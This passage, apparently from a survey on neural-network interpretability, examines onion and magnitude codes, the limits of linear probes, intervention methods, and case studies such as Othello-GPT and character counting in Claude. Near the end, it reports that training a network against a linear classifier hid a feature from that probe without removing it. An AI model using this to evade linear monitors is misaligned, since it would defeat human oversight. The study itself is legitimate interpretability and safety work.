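|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
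| 512 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At width 128, a linear probe recovers about a third of the sequences, which fits the idea that these networks mix an onion representation with linear subspaces. At width 256, it recovers 89%, even though swapping one subspace per token succeeded only 18% of the time. The swaps of whole pairs suggest that a subspace may hold a pair of tokens, such as (d, a). A linear probe could then recover d with a weighted sum even though d has no subspace of its own and overwriting it would also disturb a.

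### What a failed probe shows

We know that the width-64 states contain the sequence only because the GRU goes on to output it. A researcher who tried only a linear probe and a two-layer network, which score 1% and 4%, would naturally conclude that the sequence was absent. In a large language model, a feature that probes miss may never appear so plainly in the output, which would leave no evidence of the mistake.

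A linear probe can also score poorly because the researcher has defined the feature in the wrong terms, as happened with the black and white pieces in Othello. In both cases the low score depends on the combination of feature, probe and state, and is little evidence of whether the information is present.

A high onion probe score alone also doesn't establish that a representation is an onion. The onion probe recovers 96% of sequences from the GRUs trained without feedback, although these have linear subspaces and the onion edit works on them only 41% of the time. The probe's classifier is probably flexible enough to handle either code. If each position has its own subspace, subtracting the first token empties one subspace, and the classifier can learn to read the first non-empty one. A very low linear score combined with a high onion score on the same states does point to an onion.

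### Which claims the onion breaks

Whether the onion representation is a counterexample depends on how we define the hypothesis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) defines it as the claim that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of their vectors. The toy onion fits this definition exactly, though it violates the claims about separate directions, scaling and linear readout. The trained GRUs of width 64 seem to fit it roughly, because the onion edit usually works even though the vector it adds does not depend on the other tokens in the sequence.

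Lee and colleagues describe three further versions, which Park and colleagues formulated in 2024 for concepts with two opposite values, such as masculine and feminine. In the subspace version, if pairs of inputs differ only in the concept, the differences between their activation vectors all lie in one shared subspace. In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention version, adding a vector to the activations changes the concept's value. Park and colleagues proved that a suitable choice of inner product, the rule for measuring lengths and angles, unifies the three versions.

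In the toy onion, changing the third token from a to b always changes the state by 0.16·((0, 1) − (1, 0)), whatever the other tokens are. The subspace and intervention versions of the hypothesis therefore hold, yet no linear probe can read the third token. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only the last layer before a model's output, but it means that evidence for one version elsewhere in a network is not evidence for the others.

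Because scaling fails, standard tools would mislead anyone who used them on such a state. A sparse autoencoder trained on toy onion states would probably find the token vectors, since these form the smallest dictionary that explains the data. For the sequence b, a, b, it would assign strengths of 1.16 to b and 0.4 to a. The 1.16 is 1 + 0.16, which means that b came first and third, but someone who read the strengths as intensities would conclude that the input was mostly about b.

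A defender of the strong form could reply that we have chosen the wrong features, and that the onion is entirely linear if we define one feature per token, a count in which each occurrence at position j has weight 0.4^(j−1). The toy onion stores these 30 weighted counts in 30 separate directions, with a higher count giving a longer vector, and a linear probe reads every count exactly. The network also uses these counts, picking the token with the largest remaining count at each output step.

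The reply has some force, but it would make the hypothesis impossible to violate. Every entry of an activation vector is a linear feature of itself, so any network would satisfy the hypothesis if we could choose the features after looking at it. The weighted counts also don't identify the third token, which a person studying the network would want to know. Lee and colleagues rule out choosing features afterward by requiring researchers to fix the feature, layer and dataset in advance. With the feature "the third token is b" and the final state of a width-64 GRU, linear readout fails. This refutes the strong form of the hypothesis for these small networks but does not affect the weak form.

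### Why the onion edit also works on wide networks

The onion edit probably works on wide GRUs, which have a separate subspace for each position, because the many entries of the state can decay at different rates and so imitate gates that close one after another, as Csordás and colleagues suggest. The imitation is imperfect. If one entry holds only the third token, a correct edit needs a scale of 1 in that entry at position 3 and 0 at the other eight positions. But the edit's scale, gγ^j + βj + b, is an exponential curve plus a straight line. If γ is positive, such a curve bends in only one direction, so it can be 0 at no more than two positions. Replacing the second token must therefore disturb entries for other positions. The output can still be right because the GRU outputs only the token with the highest score, and errors in different entries can partly cancel.

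If this explanation is correct, the onion edit should improve with width even when the code stays linear. In the GRUs trained without feedback, its success rate rises from 76% to 98% as width increases from 128. Swapping one subspace per token works every time over the same range, so the rise can't come from an onion that appears at larger widths. It probably comes from the larger number of entries.

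A successful intervention therefore narrows down the possible codes but does not show which one the network uses. The LSTM trained on English words is another example, because the onion and spiral edits both work on its states. When Momeni and colleagues split the results by position, the two edits did about equally well on the first few phonemes, but the onion edit became much worse from the fourth phoneme on. By then the scale has shrunk so far that neighbouring positions look alike, and rotation provides a second cue for distinguishing them.

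Momeni and colleagues also found that an edit can fail for reasons unrelated to position. The spiral edit's accuracy rose from 72% to 87% when they excluded target words containing a three-phoneme sequence that never appeared in the training words. They take this as evidence that the statistics of English shape the positional code. Another possibility is that the decoder is less likely to produce unfamiliar words, even when the edit has rewritten the state well.

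### Whether a flexible map could fit anything

The onion edit is open to a more general objection because it relies on a nonlinear description of the state. Csordás and colleagues describe the state as a list of token vectors, one per position, plus the remainder after subtracting them. The onion probe's loop computes this list from the state, and converting the list back into the state requires only a weighted sum. The onion edit is equivalent to replacing one vector in the list and then recomputing the state.

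Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that descriptions of this general kind can be made to fit anything. They consider an alignment map, an invertible function that turns an activation vector into a new set of coordinates. The test is the same kind of swap as in distributed alignment search, which allows only rotations: researchers copy some coordinates from a run on another input, map the result back, and compare the output with what a given algorithm would produce. If the map can be any invertible function, the proof shows that every algorithm passes the test on every network, under five assumptions:

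- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activation vectors at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activation vector, the map can determine exactly which inputs went into a swap. If each output has an activation vector that produces it, the map can send the swapped coordinates to one that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The map then contains the answers itself, so passing the test reveals nothing about how the network computes. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

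They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. One experiment used sentences that introduce two people and then describe one giving something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a deep invertible network as the alignment map, a simple algorithm for this task fitted randomly initialised language models perfectly, even though these models cannot do the task. For a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The fit of linear maps followed the model's progress more closely.

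The onion edit is far more constrained than these maps. With 30 tokens and nine positions, there are 7,830 possible replacements, each of which adds a vector of 64 numbers to the state. The edit has to generate all of these roughly 500,000 numbers from 2,176 fitted parameters, which are too few to store the answers for a million training sequences. The edit also does not depend on the other tokens in the sequence, so it cannot tailor a replacement to a particular input.

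The edit can also fail, which makes it a better test. It mostly failed in the control that forced the scale to change in equal steps, and on the GRUs of the same width that use linear subspaces. A map that could fit any algorithm to any network would have succeeded in both cases.

This defence supports the edit better than the probe, because the onion probe did just as well on the GRUs with linear subspaces and so has no comparable failure to support it. The edit also has a weakness. A subspace swap copies values that the network computed from another input, whereas the onion edit takes its token vectors from a table that researchers fitted from scratch. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the tokens a meaning external to the network.

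One general response to the proof is to allow only certain maps, such as linear ones, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) instead accepts that a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, but argues that only some of these fits explain anything. An explanatory fit should predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used in the fitting. The flexible maps can fail this test. Sutter and colleagues' map stopped working when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences.

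For the onion, a demanding version of this test would fit the scale on the first six positions and use it to edit the last three. Momeni and colleagues note that a scaling formula makes predictions for positions it was not fitted on. A table with a separate scale for each position, fitted on the same six, would have no scale for the last three.

Restricting the maps to linear ones would not have been enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports linear maps that pass the intervention test for features the model does not appear to use. The method combines two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output when researchers push along it. A linear map can turn a difference along the first direction into a push along the second.

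They demonstrated this in Llama 3.1 8B by looking for a feature that represents whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Rotations alone could not find a carry feature that passed the test. A rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions did find one, and copying it between sums changed the tens digit as predicted. But one direction in that plane only separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. Deleting both dimensions lowered the model's addition accuracy slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the plane, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

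This problem only partly applies to the onion representation, because some of the evidence for it doesn't depend on a fitted map. At width 64, the gates close gradually during the network's ordinary operation, and we can observe this without training a probe or editing a state.

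## Whether magnitude codes occur in larger networks

Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs, but they suspected that onion representations could also arise in LSTMs, transformers and state-space models (recurrent networks such as Mamba that train about as efficiently as transformers). Momeni and colleagues have since found a related spiral code in an LSTM. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have looked for onion representations in a transformer, a state-space model or a linear-attention model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) mistakenly describes Csordás and colleagues' experiments as including small language models.

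Onions might be rare in language models. An onion suits recall in forward or reverse order, while a language model has to find whichever earlier word is relevant. A transformer also has less need to compress a text into one vector, because it keeps separate vectors for every earlier token. However, Csordás and colleagues point out that large language models have to fit a very large number of features into a relatively small residual stream, the running activation vector that each layer reads from and adds to. This could create the pressure to compress instead.

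### Memory in linear-attention models

Linear-attention models resemble GRUs in that they carry a state of fixed size. For each token, the model computes two vectors, a key k and a value v, and adds their product to a table S:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

The model reads the table by multiplying it by a third vector, the query. The result is a sum of the stored values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the query. The forget gate α_t shrinks older entries when it is below 1, though some versions leave out the gate.

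This design could hold either kind of code. If every token had the same key and α were always 0.4, the state after three tokens would contain their values at scales 0.16, 0.4 and 1, which is an onion code with the newest token outermost. If the keys were orthogonal, a query equal to one key would retrieve that token's value alone, whatever its scale.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much such models can recall. In one task, a model reads random key-value pairs and must return the right value when a key reappears. States with 1,024 numbers held about 32 pairs, and capacity grew in proportion to state size. At the size used in their language models, a single layer retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. An onion representation would be a poor fit for this task, because the model must find one value without first removing the others.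 The versions without a forget gate also learned faster than those with one, so a decaying scale did not seem to help.

Lindqvist and Orvieto's second task is closer to the repeat task, since the model has to copy a random sequence in order. They froze the state during copying, so the model couldn't remove tokens from it along the way. Copying capacity still grew with the size of the state, much as in the first task. Linear-attention models can therefore store an ordered sequence without an onion representation. The experiment measured how much the state holds. It doesn't show how the state marks order, or what the models would learn if they could edit the state while copying, as the GRUs could.

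One version, DeltaNet, updates the table by first erasing some or all of what is stored under the current key and then writing the new value. It can therefore overwrite a value without being given the old one, which is impossible in an onion.

The evidence on state-space models is even less direct. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba and on the transformer Pythia and reports that 99.98% of their mid-layer representations match. But sparse autoencoders are designed to find directions, so they could miss a magnitude code in both models.

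### What normalisation removes

Transformers repeatedly rescale their activation vectors to a standard size. Braun suggests that this might encourage networks to store features as directions, which rescaling does not change. This argument applies to codes that use a vector's overall length, but not to onion codes, which use the relative sizes of the vectors in a sum, because rescaling preserves those too.

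RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. In the toy onion, the sequence b, a, b has the state (0.4, 1.16), which RMSNorm turns into about (0.46, 1.34). Doubling the state first would give the same result, so RMSNorm removes information about the state's overall length. But the entry for b is still 2.9 times the entry for a, and the sequence a, b, a gives a different vector, about (1.34, 0.46).

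Normalisation does remove some information. The sequences "a" and "a, a" have the states (1, 0) and (1.4, 0), which become identical after normalisation. A network could keep them distinct by fixing a third entry at 1, because the ratio of the first entry to the third would still differ. Standard layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the entries, which would ruin a two-dimensional example but removes little information from a vector with thousands of entries. The onion probe includes layer normalisation and still decodes width-64 GRUs almost perfectly.

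Experiments on language models have mostly tested the overall length of activation vectors. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes performed almost equally well on the original vectors and on vectors rescaled to length 1, while probes given only the length stayed near chance. This is good evidence that length does not encode these concepts, but little evidence against onions, because a toy onion would give the same pattern. The states (0.4, 1.16) and (1.16, 0.4) have the same length, and a probe can tell which token came first from the direction alone.

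The length of a model's activation vectors can affect its output. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) moved the activation vectors of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model by a fixed distance, either by rotating them or by changing their length. For small moves, rotation increased the model's prediction error about 40 times as much as changing the length did. But when they used larger moves and tested whether the model preferred verbs that agree with their subjects, changing the length lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation lowered it only to 87.9%.

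Magnitude can carry information despite normalisation because, in most modern transformers, each layer normalises only the copy of the residual stream that it reads. The layer then adds its output to the unnormalised stream, so a longer residual vector makes every later addition relatively smaller. Vardhan and Teja propose that length carries information about a word's depth in the grammatical structure of a sentence, but the correlation was only 0.14, accounting for about 2% of the variance. The pattern also depends on the architecture. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, small changes in length increased prediction error about five times as much as rotations did.

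A direct test would be to train a transformer or a state-space model on the repeat task and compare the onion edit with swaps of linear subspaces, as Csordás and colleagues did for GRUs.

### Position in transformers

There is better evidence that magnitude can encode a single number, a token's position in the text. Most transformers receive position as an input. GPT-2, for example, adds a different vector at each position (*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, 2026). Position can then have its own directions, and *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) identified a 32-dimensional subspace for it in one transformer layer.

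Transformers can also learn language without any position input, and Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*. In a language model, attention at each position takes a weighted average of the vectors at that position and earlier ones. Before training, the weights are nearly equal, so the attention output at position m is roughly an average of m vectors. For independent random inputs, the variance of each entry is proportional to 1/m, because averaging more values reduces the variance.

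A linear probe would miss this signal because the entries are as likely to be positive as negative at every position. Any weighted sum of them therefore averages zero, and only its spread changes with position. Chi and colleagues used a probe with a nonlinear layer, which could recover position even from an untrained network.

The signal also survives normalisation, because the residual stream adds the attention output to the token's own vector, whose variance does not depend on position. With the sizes that Chi and colleagues used, the attention output's variance at position m is about 236/m times that of the token vector. The attention output therefore contributes over 99% of the total variance at position 1, 50% at position 236 and 32% at position 512. Normalisation makes the total the same at every position but preserves these shares, just as it preserves the ratios in an onion representation.

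Training weakens the pattern. In a model Chi and colleagues trained on web text, the lowest layer still followed the predicted decline, but higher layers departed from it. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) reports a signal that survives training better, the similarity between attention outputs at different positions. Outputs at neighboring positions, such as 10 and 11, average mostly the same vectors, so they point in similar directions, and the similarity falls with distance.

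Zuo and colleagues measured how often each signal put positions in the right order, where random ordering scores about 0.5. In the second layer of models trained to reverse strings of digits, similarity scored 0.98 and variance scored 0.61. They conclude that neither signal fully explains how the models solve tasks that depend on position. Variance does decline, but trained models probably do not rely on it alone.

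This shrinking variance also occurs in models that have another source of position information, where it can be a problem. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, found that the first-layer attention outputs of Llama-3.2-1B vary less between inputs as the inputs get longer. They also trained small transformers to find the largest item in lists of up to 16 items. Accuracy fell from 99.6% on 16 items to 78% on 1,024. Adding layer normalisation after attention raised accuracy on 1,024 items to only 81%, and the variance of individual entries in the output vectors still shrank as the lists got longer.

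Llama and many other recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to their position, so that position affects the comparison only through the distance between two tokens. Even so, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found traces of absolute position in the attention of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. One source is that attention divides its weight among more tokens at later positions, which also underlies the decline that Chi and colleagues described. The other is a signal that starts at the first token and reaches later positions through the residual stream. When Ruscio and colleagues let every position attend to the whole text, which removes the first source, the traces fell to between 9% and 35% of their original strength. Most of the effect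 was in the first five positions.

These signals can help a model compute how far into a text it is, but none of them is an onion representation, which also has to record the token at each position.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A language model could also use magnitude to count, by making a vector longer as the count rises. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, uses a different code to count characters in text with a fixed maximum line width. To predict a line break in such text, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, work out how much room is left and estimate whether the next word fits.

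Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count almost perfectly after the first layer, with an R² of 0.985. A linear probe can succeed on such a curve if some weighted sum of the activations rises fairly steadily along it, so the probe's success does not show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

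We read the count by projecting an activation vector onto the six dimensions and finding the nearest point on the curve. That point's position along the curve gives the count, and the length of the projection indicates the model's confidence. Doubling the projection therefore leaves the count unchanged, whereas in a magnitude code it would double the count. Like the circle for days of the week, this curve satisfies the scaling condition and violates only the claim that each feature has one dimension.

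Gurnee and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the character count. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they subtracted the average vector for that count and added the average vector for a different one. Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

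The model represents the count and the line width on separate curves, which helps it compare them. Attention compares vectors by their dot products. If both numbers were stored as lengths along the same direction, the dot product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking at a particular distance from the line width. With curves, the model can use rotation to produce such a peak.

In a simplified example, suppose the character count and the line width both lie on a circle of radius 1, with 2 degrees for each character. A count of 40 is at 80 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If an attention head rotates the count by 20 degrees, the two vectors line up and their dot product is at its maximum of 1. For a width of 50, this head therefore responds most strongly when 10 characters remain. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, several heads do this with different offsets, which together give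 a more precise estimate of the space left.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between giving each of the 150 counts its own dimension, which would be wasteful, and using a single dimension, which would not be expressive enough. The bends in the curve make different counts easier to distinguish than they would be on a straight line. Later, the model places the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a linear boundary separates the cases that need a line break from those that do not.

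## Features that need thresholds or combinations to read out

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses six dimensions to represent a single count. A network can also pack several features onto one axis, so that recovering some of them requires more than one threshold. We can work through such a code by hand.

### A stack of bits in one number

In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that a recurrent network can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, has an endless tape to write on, so the network needed unlimited memory with a fixed number of units. They stored a stack of bits (a list that can be changed only at its top) in the activation of one unit. Two stacks can replace the tape, one for each side of the machine's current position. One network of at most 1,058 units can run any program. The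 journal version followed in 1995.

If b_1 is the top bit, b_2 the next one and so on, the unit holds the number

q = Σ (2b_i + 1)/4^i.

A 0 in place i of the stack adds 1/4^i to the encoded value, and a 1 adds 3/4^i. The stack 1, 0, 1 is encoded as 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64, or about 0.86, and an empty stack is encoded as 0.

Each unit in this network computes a weighted sum and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. That is enough to operate the stack:

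- The top bit is clip(4q − 2).
- The stack is empty if clip(4q) is 0, and otherwise clip(4q) is 1.
- Pushing a bit b onto the stack replaces q with q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
- Popping the top bit off replaces q with 4q − 2b_1 − 1.

For 55/64, 4q − 2 is 1.44, which clips to 1, so the top bit is 1. Popping it leaves 7/16, for which 4q − 2 is −0.25. This clips to 0, so the next bit is 0. Popping that bit leaves 3/4, which gives the final 1.

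The code uses base 4 to leave a gap between stacks with different top bits. If the top bit is 0, q is below 1/2, and if it is 1, q is at least 3/4. In ordinary binary, the stack 01111 would be encoded as 0.469 and the stack 1 as 0.5. Adding more 1s to the first stack would bring the two values closer together, so no fixed slope could always tell them apart. The onion representation in small GRUs is a similar code in many dimensions, with token vectors in place of digits.

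### What one cut can recover

The table lists all stacks of two bits in order of q.

| Stack, top bit first | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.3125 | 0.4375 | 0.8125 | 0.9375 |
| Top bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A linear probe on a single number can only choose a cut and decide which side counts as 1. A cut at 0.625 recovers the top bit perfectly. The second bit alternates along the axis, so no cut recovers it. The best cut, between the first two stacks, is right for three of the four stacks, or 75% of cases if all stacks are equally likely.

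The k-th bit alternates across 2^k blocks of values. A cut after the first block gets that block right, along with every later block in which the bit is 1. That makes 2^(k−1) + 1 blocks out of 2^k, and no other cut does better, so the highest possible accuracy is

1/2 + 1/2^k.

This is 62.5% for the third bit and 50.1% for the tenth.

A trained probe can be less accurate than the best cut. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe for yes-or-no features, penalises confident mistakes more heavily instead of maximising accuracy directly. The problem is symmetric for the four stacks in the table, so the fitted boundary for the second bit falls at the midpoint, 0.625, and the probe is right only half the time.

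A nonlinear probe can recover the second bit by popping the first, which amounts to computing clip(16q − 8b_1 − 6). Each further bit takes one more step, so a network with k such layers can read bit k. A probe with a single hidden layer is much less efficient. If its units are rectified, meaning that they output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise, each unit adds one bend to the probe's output as a function of q. The probe needs about 2^k bends to track the k-th bit as it alternates between 0 and 1, so reading the tenth bit takes about 1,000 hidden units, compared with ten steps of clipping and popping. As with the onion, a nonlinear probe can fail simply because its architecture doesn't suit the encoding.

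The bits are stored linearly. For a stack of fixed length, changing the second bit from 0 to 1 adds 1/8 to q, whatever the other bits are. But all the bits share one direction, and multiplying the second bit's change by four gives 1/2, the change for the top bit. Like the toy onion, the code therefore breaks the conditions of separate directions and scaling, and the bits below the top cannot be read out linearly.

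The proof assumes exact fractions of any length. In practice, each bit of the stack takes two binary digits, so a bfloat16 number can hold only four stack bits exactly, and a 32-bit number can hold only twelve. Trained networks are more likely to put two or three features on an axis than to store a long stack there.

### Features that occupy an interval

The simplest feature that needs more than one cut is present in a middle range and absent on both sides. Suppose a network stores the temperature t in degrees Celsius along one direction, and we want to know whether it is comfortable, between 18 and 24 degrees. A single cut at 18 would also accept 30. Two rectified units solve the problem:

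relu(18 − t) + relu(t − 24).

This sum is 8 at 10 degrees, 0 at 20 degrees and 6 at 30 degrees. It is zero inside the interval and grows on either side, so a threshold just above zero recovers the feature.

If the layer stored t² as well as t, a linear probe could detect whether t is between 18 and 24. The expression (t − 18)(t − 24) = t² − 42t + 432 is negative only in that range, so the probe can check whether t² − 42t, a weighted sum of the two stored numbers, is below −432. Placing values along a curve, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with character counts, makes intervals easier to read linearly for the same reason.

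Whether "comfortable" is a nonlinear feature depends on how the layer stores temperature and on the choice of layer. If the network contains the two rectified units, their outputs are activations in the next layer, where a plain sum is enough to read out the interval.

### A puzzle network with one hidden feature

A 2026 puzzle for people learning AI safety research contains an interval feature. Its network classifies short texts. An existing embedding model turns each text into 384 numbers, and five further layers turn these into eight yes-or-no answers about numbers, questions, colours, food, sentiment, countries, people and body parts. Each answer is more than 95% accurate. The task is to find the one feature that is not stored linearly in the 64 activations after the second layer.

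One solver trained two probes for each feature, a linear one (logistic regression) and a nonlinear one (a small network with one hidden layer). The solver measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random text with the feature higher than a random text without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven features, but for "country" the linear probe's AUC was 0.487 and the nonlinear probe's was 0.987.

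The solver then looked for the simplest description of how the network stores "country". Texts that mention a country did not cluster around one point, since assigning each text to the nearer of the two class averages was right only 49.5% of the time. Other descriptions did better:

| Reading used to detect "country" | AUC |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the activations | 0.49 |
| Length of the activation vector (shorter means "country") | 0.79 |
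| Quadratic function of the eight main directions of variation | 0.97 |
| Squared position along the most important axis of that function | 0.94 |
| Squared position along the direction for "food" | 0.98 |

The most important axis turned out to be close to the direction that the linear probe had found for "food", with a cosine similarity of 0.87. The network uses one axis for both features. The sign of a text's position on it indicates food, and a position near zero indicates a country:

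| Position on the food axis | Far below 0 | Just below 0 | Just above 0 | Far above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions food | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions a country | No | Yes | Yes | No |

"Food" can be read out with one threshold, but "country" needs two. Each of the four combinations of the two features made up about a quarter of the 1,500 texts, so the network was not exploiting a correlation between them.

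How hidden such a feature looks depends on whether it is scored by accuracy or AUC, so it is safer to report both. The AUC for "country" is near chance because half of the texts without a country lie above the country texts on the axis and half lie below. If the four groups don't overlap, though, a single threshold that excludes only one end would label about 75% of the texts correctly. For the second bit of the stack, by contrast, the fitted linear probe has an accuracy of 50% but an AUC of 0.75.

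The network had 64 dimensions for eight features, so it had little need to save space, which was the solver's explanation for the shared axis. A follow-up experiment suggests another way such codes can arise. The solver trained a new version of the network to defeat a linear classifier, which was itself trained to read "country" from two dimensions set aside for that feature. The linear AUC fell to 0.52, but a nonlinear probe still scored 0.97, and all eight answers remained about 95% accurate. The country texts had split into two clumps with the other texts between them. When the solver also tried to force the country texts into two discs, they merged into a single cloud instead, and the linear AUC was 0.65.

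Training against a linear probe can therefore make a feature undetectable to the probe without removing it, which is a risk for anyone who trains a model against a linear monitor. But a network made for a puzzle is weak evidence of how often such codes arise when nobody is looking for them or training against them.

Even in this network, "country" cannot be nonlinear in every layer. The network computes each of its eight answers by applying an increasing function to a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so a linear probe on that layer could match the network's own accuracy of about 95%.

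### The Othello board

The best-known example of a feature that only nonlinear probes could recover later turned out to have a linear counterpart. It comes from a model trained on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on 20 million random legal games, given only as lists of squares played. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, since a model trained without any games from one of the four possible openings had an error rate of only 0.02%.

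The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. The researchers concluded that the model had a nonlinear representation of the board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) applied the relabelling described earlier to the same model. With each disc labelled "mine" (the colour of the player about to move) or "yours", a linear probe for ownership scored 99.6% at its best layer, slightly above the 98.7% of the best nonlinear probe for colour. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* attributes this to the model playing both black and white moves. Tracking ownership lets the model apply the same rules on every turn.

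The linear probes failed on colour because colour is the exclusive-or of ownership and whose turn it is. An exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, and here a disc is black if exactly one of "it is mine" and "White is to move" is true:

| Owner | Player to move | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | Black |
| Mine | White | White |
| Yours | Black | White |
| Yours | White | Black |

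Suppose the activation vector is the sum of one vector for ownership and one for the turn. Any weighted sum of activations then gives the two black cases the same total score as the two white cases, because each pair contains "mine" once, "yours" once, and each player's turn once. No linear probe can therefore get all four cases right, since that would require both black cases to score above the threshold and both white cases below it, making the totals differ.

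A linear probe can still identify empty squares, which make up about 53% of the board on average over a game. A probe that identified all of them and assigned disc colours at random would be about 76% accurate. The linear probes in the two papers peaked at 75% and just under 80% accuracy, so they had learned little or nothing about colour.

A nonlinear probe can compute the exclusive-or with two rectified units. Let m be 1 if the disc is mine and 0 otherwise, and let w be 1 if White is to move and 0 otherwise. Then relu(m − w) + relu(w − m) is 1 for black discs and 0 for white ones. This is the same method used to read an interval, applied to m − w. The nonlinear probes for colour most likely succeeded by computing something like this from two variables that the model stored linearly.

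Interventions confirmed that the model uses its board representation to predict moves. For 1,000 positions, Nanda and colleagues changed one square in that representation and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors without an edit and 0.10 after adding the direction for "mine" or "yours". The more complicated method of Li, Hopkins and colleagues, which adjusts the activations step by step until a nonlinear probe's output matches the new board, averaged 0.12. Adding the direction for "empty" to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

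These edits can't show whether the model stores colour or ownership. The player is fixed at any one move, so turning a black disc white also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. The attention heads are better evidence for ownership, because some attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear representation of the board, and noted that the model alternates between acting as White and as Black. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) examined the same question in several other language models, using new probing methods.

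The Othello model may not be a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis, which covers only features that the network uses. Linear readout fails for the feature "this disc is black", but the model can find every legal move from ownership alone, since the rules treat the two colours alike. Nothing in the experiments suggests that it also uses colour as such. This objection doesn't apply to the small GRUs, because their task is to output the token at each position, which is the feature that linear probes miss.

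Nanda and colleagues doubt that there is always a fact about which feature is the natural one. They imagine a model of the physical world in which a neuron holds the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or equally a linear representation of squared distance, which the model needs to calculate gravity. Looking at what later layers compute can help us choose between such descriptions, but not always. In Othello, this is harder late in the game, when the model often predicts the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where probes recover the full board. By then it may have simpler rules that don't need every square. Edits to its internal representation of the board still change its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both the rules and the board.

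### What to check before calling a feature nonlinear

The Othello case suggests a test for hidden variables. Researchers can pair the feature that looks nonlinear with each variable that a linear probe can read, label every input by whether exactly one of the two is present, and train a linear probe on the new labels. For "black" and "White is to move", the new labels give ownership, and the probe succeeds.

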